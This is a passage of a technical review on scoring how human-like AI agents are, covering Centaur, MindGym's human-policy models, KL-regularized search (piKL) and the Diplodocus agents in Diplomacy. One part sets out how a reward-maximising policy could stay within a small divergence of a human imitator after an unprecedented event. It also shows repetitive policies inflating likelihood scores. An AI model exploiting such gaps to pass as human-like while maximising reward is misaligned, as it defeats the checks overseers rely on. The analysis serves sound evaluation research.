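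Training lowered Centaur's mean surprisal from 0.58 nats to 0.44 on people whose data it had not seen. Models that psychologists designed for particular experiments averaged 0.56. Centaur also did better than its base model on Psych-201 tasks outside its training data, with an average d of 0.28.

Centaur's results make the small effects easier to interpret. Its gain of 0.14 nats raised the typical probability of a person's actual choice from 56% to 64%, but d was only 0.20 because surprisal varies so much between responses. If surprisal varied by a similar amount in Psych-201, a d of 0.14 would correspond to about 0.1 nats per response. Over a session of 100 responses, that would add up to 10 nats, making the whole session about 22,000 times less probable under the post-trained model than under the base model.

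Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, trained fourteen smaller models in the same way. All of them beat the best untrained model, which was larger than most of them, on Psych-101, but only three beat it on eighteen new experiments from Psych-201. The main group of trained models, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, all scored between 0.51 and 0.54 nats on Psych-101. Scores this close suggest a ceiling set by human variability, though the training method could also be the limit. Models like Centaur may therefore give a usable human baseline for the kinds of experiment they were trained on, but not yet for others.

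Critics suspected that Centaur mostly extrapolates from a person's earlier choices and ignores the task. Oh and Gobet tested their own models for the same problem by hiding the content of the stimuli and feedback but leaving the choices visible. By their measure, the models lost 75.7% of what they had learned, so earlier choices alone can't explain the models' success.

### Repeated games and one-off choices

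Post-training worsens predictions only in some settings. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared 120 base models with post-trained ("aligned") versions from the same developers on how well they predicted 10,050 human decisions in multi-round games. People bargained over how to divide money, negotiated a price, decided whether to believe a seller, or played simple games of cooperation and coordination. The researchers gave each model the rules and the history so far, recorded the probability it assigned to each possible answer, and correlated these probabilities with what people did.

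The base model had the higher correlation in 213 comparisons and the aligned model in 22, a ratio of 9.7 to 1. The count excludes pairs where either model gave too little probability to valid answers or where neither predicted people even moderately well. Base models still had the higher correlation by about 5 to 1 whether both models received plain text or both received the chat template, so the format doesn't explain the result.

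A ratio of wins measures how consistent a difference is but not how large. The median gap in correlation was substantial in bargaining, at 0.22 for models under 3 billion parameters and 0.36 for those of 14 billion or more. In the simple repeated games it was only 0.04 to 0.11.

The advantage disappeared or reversed when there was no history to take into account:

| Setting | Base model better | Aligned model better |
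|---|---|---|
| Bargaining, first round | 32 | 61 |
| Bargaining, later rounds | 82 | 4 |
| Negotiation, first round | 33 | 39 |
| Negotiation, later rounds | 56 | 1 |
| Persuasion, first round | 23 | 30 |
| Persuasion, later rounds | 31 | 8 |
| Games played only once | 14 | 57 |
| Choices between lotteries | 28 | 62 |

Shapira and colleagues' explanation is that alignment shifts predictions toward what people ought to do. In games played once, human choices correlate fairly well (0.62) with the Nash equilibrium, where no player can gain by changing strategy alone. Aligned models' predictions follow the equilibrium more closely than base models' do (0.41 against 0.28). Over several rounds, people return favours and retaliate, and the equilibrium predicts their choices less well.

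The change after the first round is the best evidence for this explanation, because the game and the measure stay the same. But only the bargaining result is clearly above chance in the first round. The games played once are also standard textbook material that appears often in training text.

Post-training appears to make models more like people in tests of one-off choices but less like people in tests of repeated games. Psych-201's economic games include both kinds, which may be why the average gap there is only 0.06.

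### Predicting people and acting like them

All of these scores come from replay, so they can't measure how a model behaves after its own earlier choices. Cao, Xie and colleagues (2026) point out in *mini-psych-agent* that the recorded history may even contain choices the model would almost never have made.

The difference can be large even for a very simple model. Suppose a person chooses repeatedly between two slot machines, and the better machine becomes the worse one halfway through. Over 100 turns, the person switches once, after noticing the change. A model that always predicts a repeat of the last choice is right 98 times out of 99. If the model makes the choices itself, it never leaves its first machine. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) uses a model of this kind to illustrate the problem, then tests Centaur on a similar task.

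Centaur predicted the recorded choices better than Llama did, but when generating its own choices it adapted to the switch less well than Llama, and in some runs it never adapted. This shows that better prediction of choices does not guarantee better adaptation. It is weaker evidence about how closely Centaur resembles people, because the recorded choices in this task came from a simulated learner.

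Two studies disagree about whether the Centaur model explores as people do. Both used a task in which people choose between two machines for either one turn or six, and explore more when they have longer to benefit from what they learn. In their Centaur paper, Binz and colleagues had the model make its own choices and found that it earned about as much as people (54.1 points against 52.8) and explored to a similar degree. Namazova and colleagues found that its choices did not depend on the number of turns in the way people's do. They looked at how often it chose the better machine on each turn, whereas Binz and colleagues looked at total reward and a fitted measure of exploration. It isn't clear whether this difference explains the disagreement.

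A model can also describe human behaviour accurately without reproducing it. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked GPT-4o for a random whole number from 1 to 100, and it answered 42 in 78% of calls. When they asked it to choose A 70% of the time and B 30%, it chose A in all 200 calls, though it could state the right proportions when asked to describe them. They also had the model answer survey questions in the role of many different people. The distribution of those answers was more than twice as far from the real distribution as the model's direct estimate was.

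*Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) found that base models were better at answering survey questions as individual people would, while post-trained models were generally better at estimating the overall distribution of answers. So a post-trained model's knowledge of people is poor evidence that it will act like them.

### Finding out how the strategies differ

A likelihood measures the size of a difference but not its nature. Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026) studied how people and language models differ at rock-paper-scissors in *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*. They used records of 411 people playing 300-round games against bots whose moves follow exploitable patterns, and had four language models play the same bots. Unlike the replay tests, this experiment recorded the models' own choices.

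Wang and colleagues then used AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs and the system keeps the ones that score well. The score rewarded programs for predicting a player's next move and for being simple. For each kind of player, they took the simplest program that predicted almost as well as the best one.

To compare players, each program was refitted to every other player's games. The human program predicted the language models less well than the models' own programs did, and the models' programs were also worse than the human program at predicting people. The programs for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.1 each predicted the other two models almost as well as their own.

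Because the programs are readable, they also suggest how the models differ from people. All of them track the opponent's past moves, but the human program only counts how often the opponent has played rock, paper and scissors. The two Gemini programs keep separate counts for each previous move, such as how often the opponent plays paper after rock, and the GPT-5.1 program keeps a more detailed record than that. These three models also won more often than people and found the patterns sooner, although people eventually reached a similar win rate. The fourth model, GPT OSS 120B, kept only simple counts and did worse as the games went on. A single measure of distance from human play would not show that three of the models track their opponents in more detail than people do and the fourth doesn't.

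Wang and colleagues treat the programs as hypotheses about how the players choose, since a program can predict moves well without working as the player does. Skill is a confound here too, because the human program describes average players, and Wang and colleagues expect experts to track their opponents in more detail. Fitting a separate program to the people who won as often as Gemini or GPT-5.1 would help show whether these models play in an unusual way or just play well.

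## Interactive psychology tasks: scoring an agent's own choices

To judge an agent that makes its own choices, a researcher needs to know what people would do after the same earlier choices, but often no person has made them. Cao and colleagues address this in MindGym, a set of 25 interactive psychology tasks released in November 2026. They trained a human-policy model for each task and used it to score the agent's choices in any situation it reached, much as Maia can score a chess engine.

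### Tasks, agents and memory

In each task, a program describes the current situation in text, takes the agent's action and works out what happens next. In the ultimatum game, the agent accepts or rejects 20 offers to divide 100 points, and a rejection leaves both sides with nothing. In the balloon task, each pump adds a point, but if the balloon bursts before the agent cashes out, the agent loses that balloon's points. In 23 of the tasks, the agent picks from a list of options. In the other two, it gives ratings or estimates, which Cao and colleagues score separately.

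The human data come from Psych-201 and other public datasets, whose tasks differ somewhat from the agents' versions. In the Stroop task, for example, people name the ink colour of a word that may spell a different colour. The text version states the ink colour, which removes most of the difficulty. Cao and colleagues collected no human data on the text versions, so some differences between agents and people may come from the format.

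They tested three language models (GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Qwen3.8 Flash) with extended reasoning switched off. A model knows only what the surrounding program puts in its prompt, so the researchers could vary its memory:

- Stateless agents see only the instructions and the current situation.
- Cumulative agents also see the full history.
- Window agents see the last six steps.
- Retrieval agents see the six earlier steps whose wording is most similar to the current situation.
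- Surprise agents see summaries of earlier events, with a new event starting whenever something unexpected happens.

### The human-policy models and the score

Each human-policy model is a small recurrent network, which reads a sequence one step at a time and carries a running summary forward. Its inputs are numbers that encode information such as the options, the last choice and its outcome, and it outputs a probability for each possible next response. The networks were trained on about 80% of the participants in each task, from around 90 for Stroop to more than 37,000 for a gambling task. On participants outside the training data, their accuracy was on average 37.6 percentage points above chance. In a task about paying for information, however, a simpler kind of model predicted human choices better, with a mean surprisal of 0.59 nats against 0.67 for the network.

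These networks could predict well in replay and still fail when acting for themselves, like the slot-machine model that always repeats the last choice. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) analyses this problem. Cao and colleagues therefore also let their networks play some tasks alone. They compared the networks with people on 14 features of whole sessions, such as how often a player switches decks in a card-gambling task, and the human average fell within the networks' range on all of them.

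To score an agent, the frozen network reads the agent's own history and gives a probability for its next action. The score is the mean log-likelihood:

S = (1/T) Σ ln p(aₜ | the agent's history so far)

T is the number of decisions and aₜ is the agent's action at step t. The score is mean surprisal with the sign reversed, so a score closer to zero means that the network assigns higher probabilities to the agent's actions. A score of −0.458 corresponds to a typical probability of 63%.

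Some tasks are more predictable than others, so Cao and colleagues convert the score to a scale they call completeness:

completeness = (S_agent − S_random) / (S_human − S_random)

The measure is 0 for random choice and 1 for the average score of held-out participants, whose data the network never trained on. It can exceed 1.

### Why memory raised the score

Average completeness rose from 0.664 without memory to 0.885 with it. All four kinds of memory raised it for all three models. Cumulative memory, which includes the full history, gave each model its highest score, at 1.005 for GPT, 0.944 for DeepSeek and 0.835 for Qwen. Taken literally, GPT's score means that its choices were slightly more human-like than the average person's.

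On average, an agent's surprisal is its entropy plus its KL divergence from the human-policy model. An agent can therefore raise its score either by moving closer to that model or by becoming more predictable. To separate these two effects, Cao and colleagues recovered the action probabilities of DeepSeek and Qwen in 20 tasks. With Cumulative memory, DeepSeek's score rose by 0.228 nats per decision. Its entropy fell by 0.174, which accounts for 76% of the gain, and its KL divergence fell by 0.054. Across both models, lower entropy accounted for 76–95% of the gain with Cumulative, Window and Surprise memory. With Retrieval memory, the KL divergence rose.

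The reductions in KL divergence are small and uncertain. None was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and DeepSeek's reduction was 0.024 instead of 0.054 when estimated a second way. Cao and colleagues therefore describe the gain as greater predictability and compatibility with the human policy, not as greater human-likeness.

They also scored some very simple policies on the same 20 tasks:

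| Policy | Mean score | KL from the human-policy model | Tasks where it scores at least as well as people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out people | −0.438 | about 0 | – |
| Human-policy model, sampling its choices | −0.452 | 0 | 7 |
| Human-policy model, always its top choice | −0.130 | 0.130 | 20 |
| The best single action, repeated | −0.297 | 0.297 | 17 |
| Random choice | −1.151 | 0.302 | 0 |
| DeepSeek, Stateless | −0.637 | 0.200 | 5 |
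| DeepSeek, Cumulative | −0.409 | 0.146 | 12 |
| Qwen, Stateless | −0.713 | 0.166 | 2 |
| Qwen, Cumulative | −0.555 | 0.136 | 7 |

A policy that repeats one action throughout a task scores better than people in most tasks, but measured by KL divergence, it is about as far from human behavior as random choice is.

### Always answering "non-match"

In the N-back task, letters appear one at a time, and the player judges whether each matches the letter a given number of steps earlier. A player who always answers "non-match" isn't doing the task, and their balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on matches and non-matches, is 50%, the same as guessing. But this policy scores −0.249, higher than the −0.458 that real people score.

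GPT without memory came close to always answering "non-match". It couldn't see the earlier letters, gave that answer 96.3% of the time and had a completeness of 1.101. With its full history it could do the task, and its balanced accuracy rose from 49.7% to 77.5%, but its completeness fell to 0.975.

This is the fault seen in the three-option example, where always taking the favourite option gave a lower surprisal than copying people exactly. The agent's history can make it worse here, because the network also reads the agent's earlier answers and may come to predict more of the same. As a rough check, the published figures imply that random choice would have scored about −1.4 along the histories of GPT without memory and about −1.0 along those of GPT with full memory. A lower value means that the network's predictions favoured one answer more heavily. The zero point of the completeness scale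 therefore depends on the agent. A score of −0.60 would be a completeness of about 0.85 on the first scale and 0.75 on the second, so the more repetitive agent, GPT without memory, would get a higher completeness for the same score.

KL divergence corrects the ranking because it subtracts the agent's entropy from its surprisal. A policy that always answers "non-match" has no entropy, so its KL divergence equals its full surprisal, 0.249. DeepSeek with Cumulative memory has a much worse score, −0.467, but its KL divergence is only 0.042, because most of its surprisal comes from varying its answers about as much as people do.

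The correction has limits, because KL(policy‖people) adds only a small penalty when a policy leaves out the less common choices that people make. In the table, the policy that always takes the human-policy model's top choice never makes any of those choices, yet its KL divergence is 0.130, slightly lower than either agent's.

### Models that don't reveal their probabilities

The likelihood score needs only the actions an agent took, while KL divergence also needs the probabilities of the actions it might have taken. GPT-5.6 Luna did not return those probabilities, so it is unknown how much of its high completeness comes from predictability. Other closed models pose the same problem. *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) notes that some commercial interfaces give probabilities for only the few most likely tokens, and others give none.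 Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* page lists requests for token probabilities among the settings the interface ignores.

Action probabilities can be hard to obtain even from open models. Cao and colleagues resubmitted 180,244 decisions to DeepSeek and Qwen and recorded the probabilities of the five most likely tokens. This worked because each action was a single number and the models answered without reasoning first. When a model reasons before it acts, the probability of its final answer depends on the reasoning it wrote. To find the action's overall probability, a researcher would have to average over all the reasoning the model could have written.

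Another option is to give the model the same situation many times and count its answers. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) tried this on a model whose true probabilities were available for comparison. The correlation was 0.71 with one sample, 0.85 with four and 0.92 with sixteen. A good ranking was enough for that study, but KL divergence requires accurate values. With two plausible options and sixteen samples, the simplest estimate of entropy is too low by about 0.03 nats on average, which makes the KL divergence too high by the same amount. This error is as large as the reduction Cao and colleagues found for Qwen with Cumulative memory. Statistical corrections can remove much of it, but sampling every MindGym decision sixteen times would still take nearly three million calls.

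### Repeating one door

Castle two-step has 100 training rounds. In each round the player chooses one of three doors, then one of three more, and receives a bundle of resources. The doors always lead to the same bundles, but a bundle's value depends on the prices of its resources. A good player learns where the doors lead and chooses according to the prices.

GPT with Cumulative memory had a completeness of 1.249 on this task, well above the human average, but it repeated its previous first door on 95.8% of transitions between training rounds. To see how unusual that was, Cao and colleagues had the human-policy model play the task by itself in 10,000 simulated experiments. The average repetition rate was 49.5%, and 95% of the experiments fell between 39.0% and 62.6%. This range is for averages over several simulated players, so an individual person could well fall outside it.

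In the recorded human data, participants repeated their first door after a rewarded round only 25% of the time if the goal had since reversed. GPT with three of the four kinds of memory, and DeepSeek with all four, did so 81–99% of the time. Namazova and colleagues similarly found that Centaur kept following an outdated rule more often than people do on a card-sorting test outside its training data.

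KL divergence may not catch a policy that never varies, because for such a policy it is just the score with the sign reversed, so a high score means a low divergence. Suppose one person in a hundred always opens the same door. A perfect predictor of people would at first assign the repeats a low probability, then a probability close to 1. However long the game lasts, the total surprisal of the repeats can't exceed ln 100, or 4.6 nats, which averages less than 0.05 nats per repeat over 100 rounds. The silent teacher in the experiment by Cohen and colleagues benefited in the same way.

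Comparing whole sessions reveals differences that the step-by-step score misses. Cao and colleagues calculated 44 features of agents' behaviour in nine tasks and checked whether each fell within the human-policy model's 95% range. For agents without memory, 53% of the features did. With memory, the share fell to between 34% and 47%, depending on the kind of memory, even though completeness rose. Some differences were extreme, as in the balloon task, where people attempted 36.7 pumps per balloon on average, while the agents' averages ranged from 1.5 to 5.3.

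### Replay compared with closed-loop evaluation

Cao and colleagues also tested whether replay and closed-loop evaluation give different results. They ran DeepSeek and Qwen both ways on four tasks, with four memory settings and five pairs of runs for each combination. In the replay runs, the program prompted the agent for an action, scored it, and carried out the next action in a fixed sequence produced by the human-policy model. In the closed-loop runs, the program carried out the agent's own action.

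The agent's proposal differed from the fixed action 43–53% of the time. In Castle two-step, the replay and closed-loop runs offered different second-stage doors in 66.6% of rounds. The best memory setting changed between replay and closed loop in four of the eight combinations of task and model, though some of the margins were small. Memory raised the score by 0.389 nats in replay and 0.265 in the closed loop, but with only four tasks, the difference between these gains could easily be due to chance.

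Agents scored as more human-like in the closed loop than in replay in 31 of the 32 combinations of task, model and memory setting, even though their mistakes can build up in the closed loop. One likely reason is that the human-policy model adapts to the agent's habits when it reads the agent's own history. In replay it reads a more varied, human-like history, and an agent that keeps proposing the same action doesn't fit that history. The results for simple policies fit this explanation. On the replayed histories of these four tasks, repeating the best single action scored −1.28, far below the −0.69 of a policy that samples from the human-policy model. In the closed-loop results for 20 tasks, repetition had scored well above sampling. Replay is therefore a useful check for repetitive behaviour, although it can't show where the agent's choices would have led.

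A model's success when acting alone is separate from either score. *S1CogBench* (Hou, 2026) tested models on predicting recorded human choices and on performing the same tasks themselves. In a card-sorting task, the model Nox was the most accurate of seven open models when acting for itself, but it predicted human choices worse than uniform guessing did. In a task about exploring two options, Nox came first at both acting and predicting. The card-sorting ranking changed when every model had to take its most probable action, so part of the disagreement between acting and predicting comes from how researchers turn probabilities into choices.

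### Situations people rarely reach

Closed-loop scores depend on the human-policy model being right about situations that the agent creates. Cao and colleagues tested their networks on human histories, and they acknowledge that scores on agents' histories are extrapolations. The further an agent departs from human practice, the more time it spends in situations for which the network has little or no human data. An agent that cashes out thirty balloons in a row after two pumps each has a history very unlike the typical participant's, so the network's probabilities for its next move are largely guesswork. A bizarre action can look fairly ordinary if the network spreads its probability widely there, and a network that is confident and wrong may rate a sensible human response as very unlikely for a human.

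Cohen and colleagues prove a version of this problem for an idealised imitator that considers every computable explanation of human behaviour and gives simpler ones more weight. Once something unprecedented happens, some policy can earn almost the maximum reward while its total KL divergence from the imitator stays below a fixed bound. The bound depends mainly on the length of the shortest description of the reward and the unprecedented event. More human data doesn't lower it, because "people act as usual" and "people act as usual until this event, then maximise reward" fit any record from before the event equally well. MindGym's networks are far from this ideal, but if two models differ only outside the recorded human histories, those histories can't show which model is right.

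Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any well-supported model gives it. With high probability, this value never exceeds the true human probability, so a small KL divergence from the cautious imitator implies a small one from people. The exact method requires too much computation to be practical. A researcher could approximate it by training several networks on each task and looking for situations where their predictions differ, but networks trained on the same data may make the same mistakes.

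As a direct test, Cao and colleagues propose giving people the histories that agents have produced, recording what they do next and comparing their choices with the network's predictions. A training method called DAgger already works in a similar way. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026) explains that an expert shows what to do in situations the learner itself has reached, and these answers are added to the training data. In the worst case, errors grow with the square of the task's length under plain imitation, but only in proportion to the length under DAgger.

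In such a test, a participant who takes over after 60 identical choices did not make those choices and may behave differently from someone who did, which is the reverse of the problem with replay. Measuring rare actions also requires many participants. If 300 people face a situation and none does what the agent did, researchers can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 1% of people would do it. Lowering that limit to one in a thousand would take about 3,000 people per situation, so researchers could test only a few situations.

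## Diplomacy: strong play held close to an imitation of people

MindGym uses a human-policy model to score an agent after it has acted. Researchers at Meta instead built such a model into the agent, which gives up some expected reward to stay close to what people would probably do. An adjustable number sets how much reward it gives up, and varying that number shows how far the agent must depart from human play to get a given gain in strength. They tested the agent mainly in Diplomacy, a board game that is hard to win without help from other players.

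### Why Diplomacy punishes unexpected strategies

In Diplomacy, seven players command the armies and fleets of European powers and compete for 34 supply centres. Whoever holds 18 wins. Each turn, all players write their orders in secret and reveal them together. A unit can hold, move, or support any player's unit in holding or moving, and a fleet can also carry an army across water. If the game ends in a draw, each player's score is the square of their number of centres, divided by the sum of everyone's squares. Seven equally good players would therefore average one seventh, or 14.3%. Players usually negotiate before writing orders, but most of this research uses the "no-press" version, in which they can communicate only through their moves.

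A support order works only if it exactly matches the order it supports. Two allies attacking a third player may have several equally good ways to divide the attacking and supporting roles, and any of them works if both allies expect it. A player who picks a division the ally doesn't expect wastes both orders.

*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) showed that an agent trained without human data can do badly among agents built on an imitation of people. The agent, DORA, learned entirely by self-play. In a two-player version of the game, where there is nobody to cooperate with, it beat top human players, with an average score of 78% after a correction for luck. In the seven-player game, one DORA played against six copies of SearchBot, an agent that adds search to an imitation of people. *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (2020)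 had placed SearchBot in the top 2% of players on a Diplomacy website. DORA averaged 11.0%, less than an even share of one seventh (14.3%). When one SearchBot played against six DORAs, SearchBot averaged 1.1%.

DORA plays well with partners that share its habits, but two DORA agents trained from different random starts don't share them. A single copy of either one averaged 3–8% among six copies of the other. So self-play leads to one of many sets of conventions, which include the human set, rather than to one correct way of playing that people have failed to find.

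### How piKL chooses an action

Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, introduced a method called piKL to keep an agent near the human conventions. It needs an imitation policy τ, trained on human games, and an estimate Q(a) of the value of each action a. The agent's policy π maximises

Σ π(a) Q(a) − λ · KL(π‖τ)

The first term is the expected value. The second is a penalty for departing from the imitation policy, and λ sets its size. (Developers often use a similar penalty when they train language models.)

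The best policy has a simple form. Define

π\*(a) = τ(a) · exp(Q(a)/λ) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Rearranging gives ln τ(a) = ln π\*(a) + ln Z − Q(a)/λ. Substituting this for ln τ(a) inside the KL divergence cancels the expected value, and what the agent maximises becomes

λ ln Z − λ · KL(π‖π\*)

Z doesn't depend on π, and a KL divergence is zero only when the two policies are the same, so the maximum is at π = π\*. The agent's probability of taking each action is then proportional to the action's imitation probability times exp(value/λ).

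Suppose the imitation policy chooses among three actions with probabilities 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, and only the third has any value, which is 1. With λ = 0.5, the third action's weight becomes 0.10 × e², or 0.74. Dividing the three weights by their total of 1.64 gives probabilities of 0.37, 0.18 and 0.45.

| λ | First action | Second action | Third action | Expected value | KL(policy‖imitation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
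| Infinite | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.51 | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 1.58 |
| 0.1 | 0.0003 | 0.0001 | 0.9996 | 1.00 | 2.30 |

The first action stays twice as likely as the second at every λ because the two are equally good, so departing from the human preference between them would add no value. As λ falls, the same gain in value requires more divergence. Going from λ = 1 to 0.5 adds 0.22 of value for 0.33 nats of divergence, while going from 0.25 to 0.1 adds only 0.14 for 0.71 nats. At any point on this curve, λ is the value gained per nat from a small further departure.

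In Diplomacy, an action's value depends on what the other six players do at the same moment. piKL therefore takes up to 30 likely actions for each player from the imitation policy and runs through the turn 512 times. In each run, it draws an action for every player, then uses a version of the formula above to adjust the policies based on how well each action has done so far. The agent plays the average of its policies over all the runs.

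Jacob and colleagues prove that the agent's divergence from the imitation policy can't exceed roughly the largest possible reward divided by λ. This guarantee is weak because, with scores between 0 and 1 and λ = 0.1, it allows a divergence of 10 nats in a single turn. Researchers still have to measure how close the agent stays.

### Stronger play at little or no cost in prediction

In chess and Go, Jacob and colleagues used ordinary tree search, which has a setting that acts much like λ. A high setting keeps the search near the imitation policy, and a low one makes it rely more on its value estimates. The imitation policies were Maia 1900 for chess and a network trained on professional games for Go. The table shows how often each version's top choice matched the human move, and how often it beat the imitation policy playing without search.

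| Setting | Chess: accuracy | Chess: games won | Go: accuracy | Go: games won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 53.2% | – | 57.8% | – |
| 10 | 53.6% | 72.2% | 58.1% | 73.2% |
| 5 | 54.0% | 79.5% | 58.3% | 80.5% |
| 2 | 54.3% | 88.0% | 58.5% | 87.6% |
| 1 | 53.8% | 92.2% | 58.1% | 94.6% |
| 0.5 | 52.4% | 94.4% | 57.1% | 96.4% |

At a setting of 2, search won over 85% of games in both and also predicted people's moves better. An imitation policy is weak partly because it samples its moves at random and so occasionally blunders, but the results barely changed when both sides sampled more cautiously. Maia's designers had earlier found that search made predictions worse. Jacob and colleagues attribute the difference to the search settings, because the earlier test used those of a standard engine.

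Search improved accuracy most for the players who plan most. The gain was 0.2 percentage points for players rated 1100 and 1.1 for those rated 1900. Within the 1900 group, it was 0.8 points in three-minute games and 2.2 in the slowest games.

For Diplomacy, Jacob and colleagues put one piKL agent among six copies of the imitation policy. With λ = 0.1, the agent predicted people's orders for individual units about as well as the imitation policy did, and it averaged 21.1%. They describe this as a 1.4-fold improvement and at one point call it a win rate, but it is a gain in average score, not in games won. (Measured against an even share of 14.3%, it is nearer 1.5.)

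Reducing the penalty made the agent stronger, up to a point. It averaged 52.7% with λ = 0.001 but only 46.5% with no penalty, when it also predicted human orders about 6 points less accurately. Lowering λ can reduce the expected value in Diplomacy, though never in the three-action example, because piKL applies the same λ to all seven players. An agent that searches with λ = 0 therefore models the other players as ignoring human habits too, and plans for opponents unlike the ones it will face.

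### A range of λ values

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, dropped the assumption that every player has the same λ. Their method, DiL-piKL, draws each player's λ at random from 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 in every run of the search. Each value stands for a type of player, and the higher the λ, the more closely that type follows the imitation policy rather than choosing for value. The agent plans for this mixture of types but chooses its own action with λ = 0.0001. On the first turn it uses 0.01 instead, so that its openings are varied and look more like human ones.

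They used the method to train an agent, Diplodocus, by self-play with the imitation policy fixed, and then to choose the trained agent's moves. They trained two versions, Diplodocus-High with λ values of 0.01 and 0.1, and Diplodocus-Low with 0.0001 and 0.1. For comparison, they retrained DORA and a similar agent that started from the imitation policy but had no penalty. Both drifted away from human play during training. Diplodocus-High became much stronger while still predicting human orders well, so the continuing penalty, rather than the human starting point, kept the agent close to human play.

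The agents then played 200 anonymous games against 62 people, from beginners to experts, with one agent and six people in each game. Diplodocus-High averaged 27% and Diplodocus-Low 26%, each with a standard error of 4 points. They ranked first and third among the 43 participants who played at least five games, on a rating that adjusts for opponents' strength and the country played. DORA averaged 13% and ranked 32nd.

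A fourth agent, trained to do as well as possible against the imitation policy, averaged 23% and ranked sixth. Bakhtin and colleagues say the margins of error are too wide to show that Diplodocus is better than this agent or than the best people. The stronger evidence that Diplodocus is better than the fourth agent comes from games among AI agents, where its two versions averaged 28–29% and the fourth agent averaged 18%, with standard errors of 1 point.

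Three expert players also reviewed games without knowing which agent had played them. Two chose Diplodocus-High as the most human-like and one chose Diplodocus-Low. One expert thought DORA misjudged what people were likely to do. When it played Turkey, for instance, it kept leaving itself open to Russia and didn't account for vindictiveness.

### Human-like orders and unfamiliar plans

Diplodocus adopted plans that experienced players avoid, even though it stayed close to an imitation policy. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports the observations of Markus Zijlstra, an expert who helped develop Cicero, Meta's agent for the version of the game with negotiation. People usually play Germany as a land power, but Diplodocus built fleets and attacked Scandinavia, leaving its border with France weak. Most French players didn't exploit this, because they saw no threat in a German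 navy. In another game, Diplodocus played England and abandoned its entire homeland, so it could not build new units. It later recaptured the homeland and finished in a very strong position.

The size of λ helps explain this. Suppose the imitation policy gives one action a millionth of the probability it gives another. Under the formula, the agent is equally likely to take either action if the rarer one is worth 13.8 × λ more, since ln 1,000,000 is 13.8. With λ = 0.1, that is 1.38, more than the largest possible score, so the agent will almost never take the rarer action. With λ = 0.0001, the setting Diplodocus uses for its own moves, it is 0.0014, or about a seventh of a percentage point of score, so a small estimated advantage is enough for the agent to choose almost any move, however rarely people play it.

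Prediction accuracy could not have revealed these plans, because a German player who builds fleets gives each fleet ordinary orders, and only the combination is unusual.

Zijlstra suspects that he and other experienced players could raise their average score by adopting the German opening, but he still doesn't play all of it. He dislikes throwing away a game he would otherwise do well in, and says that experience teaches people to wait and see who is friendly. Some of the agent's departure from human play may therefore come from aiming for a high average score instead of consistent results, and not from better foresight.

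### How much departure strength requires

The curve of strength against divergence can help control for the skill confound. A strong policy has to depart somewhat from weaker human play, and the curve shows the smallest departure that achieves a given strength. Any departure beyond that minimum needs an explanation other than skill.

In the three-action example, suppose a policy takes the first action 55% of the time, the third 45% and the second never. Its expected value is 0.45, the same as piKL's with λ = 0.5, but its divergence from the imitation policy is 0.63 nats instead of 0.41. The extra 0.22 nats comes from avoiding the second action, which gains nothing. The derivation above implies that this split is exact for any policy π with the same expected value as π\*:

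KL(π‖τ) = KL(π\*‖τ) + KL(π‖π\*)

The first part is the departure that the policy's strength required, and the second is the rest.

For whole games, a researcher would have to estimate the curve by running piKL at several values of λ and recording its strength and average divergence each time. The researcher could then compare the policy under study with the piKL agent of equal strength. Values of λ can't be compared between games, because they depend on the scale of the scores. If every score is multiplied by 25, λ must also be multiplied by 25 to produce the same policy.

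Jacob and colleagues drew similar curves using prediction accuracy instead of divergence. The clearest is for Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own and give each other hints. A perfect score is 25. In the table, every agent plays its top choice.

| λ | Accuracy at predicting people | Score if one player searches | Score if both search |
|---|---|---|---|
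| Imitation policy, no search | 63.6% | 19.7 | 19.7 |
| 2 | 62.4% | 22.4 | 22.9 |
| 1 | 60.2% | 22.8 | 23.4 |
| 0.5 | 56.0% | 23.1 | 23.7 |
| 0 | 25.3% | 22.8 | 20.0 |

When both players search, accuracy falls by about one percentage point over the first 3.2 points of score gained, and by more than six over the next 0.8. Removing the penalty lowers accuracy by another 31 points and erases nearly all the gain in score. Each player searches on the assumption that the partner follows the imitation policy, which is far from true when the partner also searches without a penalty. When only one player searches, the assumption is correct and removing the penalty hardly lowers the score.

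An agent that matches people 25% of the time and scores 20.0 has therefore departed from human play much further than its strength required. The same seems true of DORA, which was weaker than Diplodocus-High against human-like opponents and worse at predicting people. Language models can also depart from good human play through lack of skill. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) found that they waste many turns ordering units to hold. Holds made up 58.9% of the orders given by one small model, Mistral-Small, and more aggressive instructions cut this to 40.8%.

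The curve shows only the smallest departure that piKL found. A better search might reach the same strength while staying closer to people, so the estimate of how far a policy must depart from human play is likely too high.

### When the imitation policy is wrong

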